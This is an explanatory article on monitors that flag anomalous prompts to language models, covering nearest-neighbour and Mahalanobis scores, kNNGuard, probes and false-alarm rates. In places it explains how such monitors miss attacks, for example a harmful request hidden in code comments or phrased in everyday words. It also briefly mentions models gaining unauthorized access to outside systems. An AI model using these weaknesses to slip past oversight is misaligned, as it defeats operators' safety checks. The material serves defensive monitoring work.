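# Nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and conformal methods for flagging anomalous inputs to language models

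## What it means to flag an input as anomalous

Anomaly detection is the task of finding items that do not resemble the rest of a collection. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) lists finding financial fraud and industrial faults among the uses of anomaly detection. For a language model, the items are the prompts that people or programs send to it. The operator of a reference-set monitor stores a collection of inputs assumed to be normal, called the reference set. The monitor measures how far each new prompt lies from this set and flags the prompts that lie too far away. Many papers call the unusual inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different probability distribution than the reference set.

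Computer security has used anomaly detection since the 1980s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, where engineers search for behaviour they have already decided is undesirable, from anomaly detection, where anything unusual for a given user or machine is suspect.

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published his distance measure in 1936. Around 2000, database researchers began to define outliers by distance. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, for example, ranked each record by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Lee and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the internal vectors of deep image classifiers in 2018. Podolskiy and colleagues did the same for text classifiers in 2021, and Ren and colleagues for models that generate text in 2022. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*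 (2023) reported that most work on text still used small encoder models such as BERT. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues built a monitor that learns from safe text alone and screens prompts to large models for harm.

### From prompt to flag

Suppose a tax-advice service runs a chatbot on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The service has a reference set of several thousand past questions about deductions, deadlines and forms. A customer writes, "My landlord returned my deposit in bitcoin. Do I have to declare it?"

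The monitor needs this prompt as a vector (a list of numbers), and the language model already produces such vectors. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Qwen3.5-4B. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state or an activation. The monitor's designer has to pick a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because each position in this type of model draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Ronchetti (2026) tests the prompt filter kNNGuard in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, reading the last token at nine evenly spaced layers. In Qwen3.5-4B each of these hidden states has 2,560 numbers, so the bitcoin question becomes a point in a 2,560-dimensional space at each layer.

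The alternative is an embedding, a single vector that a separate encoder model produces for the whole text. Developers train such encoders to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors. The standard encoder in kNNGuard outputs 384 numbers and uses only the first 256 tokens, while Ganguly and colleagues run three encoders on every prompt. An embedding requires extra computation, whereas the language model already produces hidden states when it processes the text. But an embedding does not require access to the language model's internals, and it stays the same when the operator replaces that model.

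The choice of vector matters because a distance can't reflect information the vector leaves out. Ronchetti tested both kinds of vector on a task where some answers contradicted the passage they were supposed to be based on. On short inputs, with labelled examples of both kinds of answer for comparison, hidden states separated supported from unsupported answers almost perfectly, while embeddings did barely better than guessing.

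The next step is to compute an anomaly score, which is higher the less an input resembles the reference set. This can be the nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from the new vector to its k-th closest stored vector, or the Mahalanobis score, which is the distance from the new vector to the centre of the reference set, adjusted for how widely the set spreads in each direction. Suppose the bitcoin question scores 0.46.

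A score of 0.46 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of normal inputs. To set a threshold, the operator uses a calibration set of normal inputs that were not used to fit the score. If ten of 1,000 calibration questions score above 0.38, a threshold of 0.38 should flag about 1% of normal traffic. Conformal p-values, which express a new score's rank among the calibration scores as a fraction, make this estimate exact under a stated assumption. The bitcoin question scores above 0.38, so the monitor flags it.

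A flag can lead to a block, a human review or a stronger check that takes more compute. Large developers already use the third option with trained classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier that uses more compute. Because the first stage escalates exchanges rather than refusing them, it can produce many false alarms without blocking legitimate users. A later version ultimately flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. In the tax example, the second check would classify the bitcoin question as an ordinary tax query, so the customer would get an answer after a short delay instead of being turned away, as they would be under a blocking policy.

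### Guard models, probes and perplexity filters

Most operators that screen prompts use a guard model, a classifier trained on text labelled safe or unsafe. The guard model is usually a language model itself, and Ronchetti puts its typical size at 7 to 12 billion parameters. Running it delays every request, and changing the policy requires collecting new labelled data and retraining the model.

A linear probe is much cheaper to run, since it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights learned from labelled examples, and compares the result with a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained linear and more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

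A probe and a reference-set monitor can use the same hidden state, but the designer supplies examples of both harmful and harmless inputs for the probe and only normal inputs for the monitor. Training a linear probe finds the one direction that best separates the two labelled groups, and movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change the probe's output. A distance score can increase with movement in any direction. The bitcoin question is new to the tax service in a way unrelated to harm, so it can raise the distance without raising the output of a good probe.

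A system can use nearest neighbours without being a reference-set monitor. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares each prompt with 50 stored allowed prompts and 50 stored rejected ones, then takes a weighted vote among the closest. The vote depends only on relative closeness, so a prompt far from all 100 examples still receives a score between allowed and rejected, and that score does not show how far away the prompt is.

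A perplexity filter needs no harmful examples either. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. To compute it, the filter averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token given the preceding text, then exponentiates the average. *SALLIE* (2026) includes among its baselines a perplexity filter designed by Jain and colleagues in 2023, with the small model GPT-2 supplying the probabilities. This filter therefore compares an input with the general text GPT-2 was trained on rather than with the operator's own traffic. It would flag a string of random characters but most likely not the bitcoin question, which is unusual for this particular service but written in plain, fluent English.

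### What the method gains and what it costs

Flagging anomalous inputs is attractive because it requires no examples of harm. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a defender who catalogues known attacks is always behind the people inventing new ones, and that describing acceptable use avoids this problem. Their reference set contains about 40,000 prompts, drawn equally from three public collections of instructions for assistants, and no harmful text. Axelsson credited anomaly detection with the same advantage in 2000, saying it could catch attacks that are new to the system and abuses that are hard to write down as rules. The argument assumes that harmful prompts are atypical, but a harmful request in everyday words on an everyday topic may lie well inside the reference set.

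Inputs that are normal but new, such as the bitcoin question, also raise flags. In a test by Ronchetti, the reference prompts were all short, at most 256 tokens. The average vector of new short acceptable prompts pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the acceptable reference prompts, with a cosine similarity of 0.840 on Qwen3.5-4B (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For acceptable prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the similarity fell to 0.255. Length was probably not the only difference, since the short reference prompts all came from one of the benchmark's six collections. Still, the long prompts were far from the reference set despite being acceptable, so a distance score with a threshold fitted to short prompts would flag many of them.

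### Measuring a monitor

Once the threshold is fixed, two numbers describe the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore matches false-alarm rates when it compares monitors with the refusals of the models they watch. It sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compares how many harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

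When researchers want a figure that does not depend on one threshold, they usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another common figure, FPR@95, is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful inputs.

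AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Ganguly and colleagues tested several detectors on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts. The commercial toxicity scorer Perspective API had a high AUROC of 0.921, but to catch 95% of the offensive posts it would have to flag 52% of the safe prompts (its FPR@95). The best version of their own monitor had an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR@95 of 2.0%. Some of that lead may come from a difference in genre, because the safe examples were instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones were social-media posts.

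### When harmful prompts are rare

None of these measures depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, but in deployment that share can determine whether a monitor is useful. Suppose a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 50% screens one million prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Normal prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
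| All prompts | 10,049 | 989,951 | 1,000,000 |

A reviewer would read about 200 flagged prompts for each harmful one, and the monitor would still miss half of the harmful prompts. Yet it could look excellent in a paper, because its detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.95 if the scores of normal and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, then

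precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

When π is 0.0001, the false-alarm rate limits precision more than recall does. Perfect recall would only raise precision from 0.5% to 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at the original recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.005%, or one normal prompt in 20,000.

Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated its size for a small computer network that produces one million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that flags every intruder's record needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. He also cited studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

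The problem tends to be hard to see in test results. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in the records of AI agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of the traffic, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

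The share of prompts that are harmful depends on what the operator counts as harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use. At that rate, about 81% of the flags raised by the monitor in the table would be correct. Narrow and serious categories of harm are far rarer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million internal transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access escalated 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, and a second scan by Claude reduced these to four incidents.

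When people do the second reading, the threshold depends on how many prompts they have time to read. A team that can read 500 false alarms in every million prompts needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. At that rate, under the same bell-curve assumption, the monitor in the table would flag about 17 of the 100 harmful prompts, down from 50.

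## Scoring by distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score to deep image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). Nothing in their procedure is specific to images. For the tax-advice service it would run as follows:

1. Pass every reference question through the model and take its vector, for example the last-token hidden state at one layer.
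2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1, and store the results.
3. When a new prompt arrives, compute and normalise its vector in the same way.
4. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the new vector to every stored one, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest. This is the anomaly score, r_k.
5. Flag the prompt if r_k exceeds a threshold. Sun and colleagues place the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, which requires no examples of anomalies.

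They tested the score on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with photographs from four other collections as the anomalies. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour score caught 62% of the anomalies and the Mahalanobis score caught 37%, using the same network. (The paper lists these results as an "FPR95" of 38% and 63%. It treats normal images as the positive class, so there the term means the share of anomalies missed when the detector flags 5% of normal images.)

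The network that produced the vectors mattered as much as the score. Both figures come from a network with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors for images of the same class together. With vectors from an ordinary classifier, the nearest-neighbour score caught only 45%.

### From distance to density

A large r_k means that normal inputs are rare in the region around the new one. To see why, draw a ball around the new vector x that just reaches its k-th nearest stored vector. The ball has radius r_k and contains k of the n stored vectors, so about k/n of normal inputs should fall inside it. If the density of normal inputs is roughly constant across the ball, that share also equals the density at x times the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume is V r_k^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Setting the two expressions equal gives

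p(x) ≈ k / (n V r_k^d).

Since k, n, V and d are the same for every input, a larger r_k always means a lower estimated density, so ranking prompts by r_k ranks them by estimated rarity. Normalised vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, so their d is one less than the number of coordinates. With kNNGuard's 384-coordinate embeddings, a 1% increase in r_k cuts the estimated density by a factor of about 45. The density values are therefore far too sensitive to use directly, but their order is still informative.

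Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on r_k matches the best possible decision rule, given the estimated density, if anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of normal data. This assumption is reasonable for unfamiliar photographs when nothing is known about where they will fall, but less so for harmful prompts, because the people writing them can choose where they fall.

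With k = 1, the score depends on a single stored prompt, so one stray entry in the reference set can make everything near it look normal. With a large k, the score can depend on prompts outside the new prompt's own neighbourhood. If the tax service has stored only 20 questions about inheritance and k is 50, the 50th neighbour of a new inheritance question must be about another topic, which makes the question look more anomalous than it is. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 and 200 for two collections of 50,000 images and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of ImageNet, the best k fell to 10. These values are about one to four neighbours per thousand stored images, which would suggest a k of 5 to 20 for a service with 5,000 stored questions.

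### The local outlier factor

With a single threshold on r_k, a given distance counts as equally unusual everywhere, but reference points are rarely spread evenly. The tax service may hold hundreds of nearly identical questions about the filing deadline and a more scattered set about foreign income. Breunig and colleagues proposed the local outlier factor for such collections in 2000. In its simplest form, the factor is the new input's r_k divided by the average r_k of its k nearest neighbours, with each neighbour's r_k measured to the other reference points. A value near 1 means the new input is about as isolated as its neighbours.

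The full definition smooths the distances by replacing them with reachability distances. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is the larger of o's r_k and the actual distance between x and o. The local density of x is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours. The local outlier factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of x.

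Take the reference points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 6 and 7 on a line, with k = 1, and score two new points:

| New point | Nearest reference point | Distance to it (plain score) | That point's distance to its own nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The plain score ranks 8 as more anomalous than 0.6, but the local outlier factor reverses the order under both its simple and full definitions. Points 5, 6 and 7 are spaced one unit apart, so 8 continues the pattern, whereas 0.6 is four times as far from its group as the group's members are from each other.

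The right order depends on what the operator wants to catch. A slightly unusual deadline question gets a high local outlier factor only because the other deadline questions are so alike, which is a poor reason to flag a customer. Exact duplicates make this worse. With k = 1, a neighbour with a copy in the reference set has a spacing of zero, so the ratio becomes infinite, and an operator would need to remove duplicates first. The one direct comparison by Sun and colleagues used the small-image collection CIFAR-10 as the normal data and identical vectors for both methods. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the local outlier factor caught 60% of anomalies and the plain distance caught 89%.

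### Why distances bunch together

In high-dimensional data, the distances between different pairs of points tend to be nearly equal, an effect that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call distance concentration. It follows from adding up many coordinates. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the m terms are independent, the average of the sum grows in proportion to m, but its random variation grows only with the square root of m. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the consequence for the distance itself:

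standard deviation / mean ≈ σ / (2μ√m),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one coordinate's squared difference. For points scattered evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, μ is 1/6 and σ is about 0.197. Distances then vary by about 8% of their average in 50 dimensions and by 1.2% in 2,560, the size of a hidden state in Qwen3.5-4B. Even the closest point is far away. With 10,000 random points in the 50-dimensional cube, *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) puts the median distance to the nearest point at 1.97, when the average distance between two points is 2.87.

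Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved more generally that if the variance of the distances, divided by the square of their average, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, the farthest point ends up almost exactly as close as the nearest. In their simulations, the two could become hard to tell apart by distance with as few as 15 dimensions. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, later proved the converse, so the nearest and farthest distances remain distinct when this relative variance does not shrink to zero.

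Real vectors often keep the contrast between near and far points because their coordinates depend on one another. In the extreme case given by Beyer and colleagues, every coordinate of a point has the same value, so all the points lie on a line and the problem stays one-dimensional however many coordinates there are. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that real data generally lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around them. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, whereas they would be no more accurate than chance if distances concentrated fully.

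The CIFAR-10 result is evidence of the same kind. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on the error of the density estimate with two terms, 1/√k and (k/n)^(1/d). With their 50,000 images, 512 coordinates and k = 50, the second term is 0.987, barely below its maximum of 1. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at this sample size, yet the detector caught 89% of the anomalies. The images probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways.

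Distance concentration is also less of a problem for a monitor than for a search engine, which must distinguish the nearest document from the second nearest. A monitor only needs r_k to be larger for anomalous inputs than for normal ones, and if normal scores are tightly bunched, a small rise is easy to detect.

The main danger for a monitor is an anomaly that shows in only a few coordinates. In the 2,560-dimensional cube, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of about 10, and a single coordinate can add at most 1. If harmful intent moves a hidden state in a few directions while topic and style move it in hundreds, the distance mostly reflects topic and style. Storing more reference prompts helps only slowly. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that the contrast between near and average points increases with the size of the collection,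 but very slowly when the dimension is high. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling typical queries to check that near and far points are clearly separated. A monitor's operator can do much the same by comparing the r_k of fresh normal prompts with the r_k of some test anomalies.

### What normalisation changes

Dividing every vector by its length leaves only its direction. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine similarity.

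On ImageNet, normalisation raised recall from about 1% to 62% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Sun and colleagues attribute the low recall without it to vector length, because their network gave normal images longer vectors than anomalous ones. Suppose a stored vector and a new normal one both have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, which puts them 10 units apart. An anomaly of length 3 with a lower similarity of 0.4 is only 9.2 units from the stored vector, so it looks more normal. After normalisation, the anomaly is farther away, at a distance of 1.10 compared with 1.00 for the normal input.

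Normalisation discards length, so the score can't flag an input whose direction is ordinary but whose length is extraordinary. It also doesn't prevent concentration. Lopez Fune shows that the cosine similarities of independent random vectors centred on zero also bunch together, with a spread of about 1/√m in m dimensions, or 0.02 in 2,560 dimensions.

### Storage and search

A nearest-neighbour monitor has to store its reference vectors. For the tax service, the vectors for 5,000 questions, with 2,560 numbers each, take about 51 megabytes for one layer at four bytes per number, or under half a gigabyte for nine layers. The vectors for all of ImageNet, with 2,048 numbers each, take about 10 gigabytes.

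Comparing a new prompt with all 5,000 stored questions at one layer requires 12.8 million multiplications. A model with four billion parameters performs roughly four billion for each token it reads, so at this scale an exhaustive search adds very little computation. The search was still practical on ImageNet, where it added about 3 milliseconds to the 7 that the network needed for each image. Sun and colleagues got nearly the same recall, 61%, using a random 1% of the stored vectors. Such sampling is less suitable for a small reference set, since 1% of 5,000 questions is 50, and many topics would lose every example.

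Larger collections need an index, a structure that lets the search skip most of the stored vectors. Traditional exact indexes save time by ruling out regions that cannot contain the nearest point. Because of concentration, the vectors here are all almost equally far from the query, so these indexes can rule out very little. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* reports that a single query reads almost the entire index, and that scanning all the data is faster.

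Approximate search is faster than exact search but sometimes misses a true neighbour. A common design groups the stored vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters nearest to the new vector. Sun and colleagues note that modern software can search billions of images this way in milliseconds. Missing a true neighbour can only increase r_k, so an operator who sets the threshold with exact search and then deploys approximate search will get extra false alarms. Running the calibration set through the same approximate index avoids this mismatch.

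### How kNNGuard works

Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard published kNNGuard in July 2026. It has a labelled bank of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. Ronchetti gives the formulas and the standard settings.

Each prompt first gets a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asks the model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, a step Abdelfattah and colleagues describe as optional. With this instruction, the last hidden state probably encodes, in part, the model's own verdict. The filter also can't simply reuse the hidden states from the assistant's normal processing, which follows a different system prompt.

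The filter takes the last token's hidden state at each of nine layers. From each coordinate it subtracts the bank's mean, then divides by the bank's standard deviation so that coordinates with a wide range don't dominate. It then scales the vector to length 1.

Some layers separate the two groups better than others. For each layer, the filter computes a Fisher ratio, which is the squared distance between the average allowed vector and the average rejected vector, divided by the sum of the two groups' internal variances. It calculates these averages and variances from the standardised vectors before scaling those vectors to length 1. A softmax function turns the nine ratios into weights that add up to 1. If one layer's ratio is 1 higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the weight.

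To score a new prompt, the filter finds its 13 nearest bank entries at each layer by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Each neighbour is weighted by 1 divided by its distance. The layer's score is the rejected neighbours' share of the total weight, from 0 to 1, and the hidden-state score is the weighted average of the nine layer scores. In practice, this weighting may give nearly the same result as a simple count. In one of Ronchetti's tests on short prompts, the average distance to the 13 nearest entries was 0.706. If those distances ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, the closest neighbour would have only 15% more weight than the farthest.

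The filter computes a second score in the same way from the embeddings of a small sentence encoder. Each score's confidence is its distance from 0.5. If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, the filter uses the score with the higher confidence. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. With a hidden-state score of 0.9 and an embedding score of 0.6, the confidences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the result is 0.9. With scores of 0.7 and 0.35, the confidences are 0.2 and 0.15, so the result is the weighted average, 0.55.

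### The reported results

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains: code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| | Average F1 | False-alarm rate plus miss rate | Time per prompt |
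|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

Both rivals are Nvidia guard models. The kNNGuard paper tested each guard model only in the domains relevant to it, and cautions that the averages are not fully comparable.

kNNGuard's F1 also varies widely between domains. It was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, where the task is to keep an assistant on its subject. If its 87.4% average is the simple mean of all six domains, the three safety and security domains average only about 77%, slightly below the 79.2% that Safety Guard V2 scored in its own domains. kNNGuard is therefore more accurate mainly at recognising topics, and the case for using it on harmful prompts depends more on its speed and how easily it can be changed.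 Ronchetti's separate test on short content-moderation prompts gave similarly modest results, with an AUROC of 0.810 on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 on Gemma-4-E4B-it, and performance fell further on long prompts.

The bank is easy to change because it can be rebuilt quickly. Building it took 7.95 seconds with 100 prompts and just under seven minutes with 13,854. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, took nearly seven hours.

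### Unforeseen attacks

kNNGuard is a classifier and not a pure anomaly detector, because its vote depends only on the relative closeness of the nearest entries. If the distances to all these entries doubled, every weight would halve, so the shares and each layer's vote would stay the same.

Suppose the rejected half of a coding assistant's bank consists of role-play jailbreaks, and an attacker hides a harmful request in the comments of a long Python file. The 13 nearest entries may all be ordinary coding prompts, which would give the file a score of 0 and let it pass. That score does not show the operator that the file resembled none of the 100 examples. A monitor that scored r_k against normal coding prompts could still flag the file if the comments moved its vector far enough.

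A larger bank covers more kinds of attack but works on the same principle. *SALLIE* uses about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples and scores an input by the fraction of malicious ones among its nearest neighbours. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, likewise uses a database of known attacks, which the operator can extend without retraining. These systems can adapt quickly to a new attack once somebody has noticed it. The monitor that Ganguly and colleagues built learns from safe text alone, so it does not need anyone to have noticed the attack first. Contrastive scores are meant to combine the two approaches by comparing an input's distance to normal examples with its distance to harmful ones.

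An operator of kNNGuard could add an anomaly score with almost no extra computation, because the filter already computes the distance from each new prompt to all 50 allowed ones. The score would be the k-th smallest of these distances, reported separately. But 50 prompts cover only a small part of what normal users ask, so many ordinary requests would look anomalous.

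## Scoring by Mahalanobis distance

A Mahalanobis monitor doesn't need to keep the reference vectors. It summarises them by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The score of a new vector x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance from the centre after dividing each direction by its normal spread. If two uncorrelated coordinates have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre, but the first scores 3/2 = 1.5 and the second 3/0.5 = 6. The second scores higher because normal inputs stray 3 units along the first coordinate fairly often but almost never along the second.

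Mahalanobis distance can also be large for unusual combinations of ordinary values. If both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, normal points lie close to the diagonal where the coordinates are equal. The point (2, 2) scores 2.1 and (2, −2) scores 8.9, although neither contains a value that is odd by itself. In general, the eigenvectors of Σ give the directions along which the reference set varies independently. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th eigenvector and l_j is how far x lies from the centre in that direction, then D² is the sum of l_j²/λ_j over all j.

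Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which normal prompts vary a lot, so differences in topic and style are less likely to hide a small shift caused by harmful intent. But it also magnifies any shift in a direction where normal prompts barely vary, whether or not the cause is harmful. If all the tax service's stored questions are in English, the first question in Portuguese may get a very high score.

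Ranking inputs by D is the same as ranking them by rarity under a Gaussian distribution, because the Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus D²/2. A Gaussian has a single peak, but real reference sets may have several clusters. If half the tax questions sit in a tight group at −5 on some axis and half at +5, a new prompt at 0 gets the lowest possible score, even though no customer has asked anything like it. A nearest-neighbour score would flag that prompt. Every reference prompt also contributes to μ and Σ, so a few extreme ones can distort the score everywhere.

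In return, storage no longer depends on the size of the reference set. For one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, μ and Σ take about 26 megabytes whether the set contains 5,000 questions or five million.

### Estimating the covariance

The operator has to estimate Σ, usually as the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the n reference vectors. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers, Σ has about 3.3 million distinct entries. With 500 reference prompts, the estimated variance is nonzero in at most 499 directions. It is zero in at least 2,061 others, where the formula would divide by zero.

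*Igeood* (2022) describes a workaround for image classifiers that uses a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the zero-variance directions. This is a poor solution for a monitor because a prompt could move the hidden state in a direction in which the reference prompts never varied, and the score would not change. The score also stops distinguishing the reference prompts from one another. If 500 vectors span 499 directions, the rescaling always makes them equally far from one another, so each one ends up at a distance of √499, or about 22.3, from the mean, however typical or odd it is.

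Σ is invertible when there are more prompts than dimensions, but it can still be inaccurate. Suppose the tax service fits Σ to 5,000 questions, and the true variance is 1 in every direction. Random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.08 to 2.9. A direction whose variance is estimated at 0.08 gets 12 times the weight it should. For Gaussian data, new normal questions would have an average D² about twice that of the questions used to fit Σ. A threshold fitted to the reference set would therefore flag almost all normal traffic, which is why the calibration set has to be separate.

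Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v I,

where Σ̂ is the raw estimate, v is the average of its variances, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a direction with no estimated variance gets a variance of 0.1v, so movement in an unfamiliar direction now counts heavily. With α = 1, the score is ordinary Euclidean distance up to a constant factor.

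Projection keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest variances, which are easier to estimate from few prompts. It discards the low-variance directions, where a small anomaly would stand out most. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared the full and projected distances on a language model's hidden states in an early run of an experiment described below. The average AUROC was 0.871 for the full distance and 0.796 for the projected distance.

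A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero, so it needs only 2,560 estimates instead of 3.3 million. But it can't detect unusual combinations of values. In the correlated example above, (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both score 2.8.

### The ring of typical distances

Distance concentration also applies to distances from the centre, so in high dimensions normal inputs don't lie near the centre. If the reference distribution is Gaussian with d dimensions, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). In 1,024 dimensions, D² has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45, so D is about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all normal vectors have a D between 29 and 35.

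The density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume near it. The ball of radius 16 has only (1/2)^1024 of the volume of the ball of radius 32. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) proves that, for any Gaussian, the length of a random vector concentrates near √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances and μ is the mean. With variances of 1 and a mean of zero, this is again √1,024 = 32.

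A vector at distance 20 is therefore very unusual, but a monitor that flags only large distances would rate it more normal than any prompt in the reference set. A two-sided score, which measures how far D lies from its typical value, would flag it.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, tested a detector called LatentBiopsy on small Qwen models. It takes the last-token hidden states of 200 harmless instructions and computes their leading principal component, the direction in which they vary most. It then measures the angle θ between this direction and the hidden state of each new prompt. The score increases with |θ − μ₀|/σ₀, a one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless angles. The detector is two-sided because the angles of harmful prompts might fall above or below the typical range.

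| Model | Harmless prompts: average angle | Harmless prompts: standard deviation | Harmful prompts: average angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat version | 67° | 15° | 103° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 101° | 10° | 75° |

Harmful prompts have larger angles than harmless ones for Qwen3.5-0.8B and smaller angles for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A rule that flagged only large angles would work on the first model but miss nearly all the harmful prompts on the second. The two-sided score had an AUROC of 0.950 on the first and 0.942 on the second.

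The reversal may have little to do with the models, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The opposite direction captures the same variance, and choosing it would change every angle θ to 180° − θ. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, that would put the harmless prompts at 79° and the harmful ones at 105°, outside the ring as in the other model. Either way, an operator without harmful examples can't know in advance which side harmful prompts will fall on.

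The evidence for the high AUROCs has other weaknesses. All 520 harmful prompts came from one collection, AdvBench, and their angles had a standard deviation of only about 2°. Llorente-Saguer suggests that they share a narrow sentence template, so the detector may have responded to the template more than the harm. He also chose the layer using the same harmful prompts he tested on, although the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. The test did not include any attempts to evade the detector.

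The test also shows why a threshold shouldn't rely on the Gaussian formula. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, precision at 90% recall was 0.899 on the Qwen3.5-0.8B chat model, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If the harmless angles had followed a Gaussian distribution, the same threshold would have flagged only about 3% of them.

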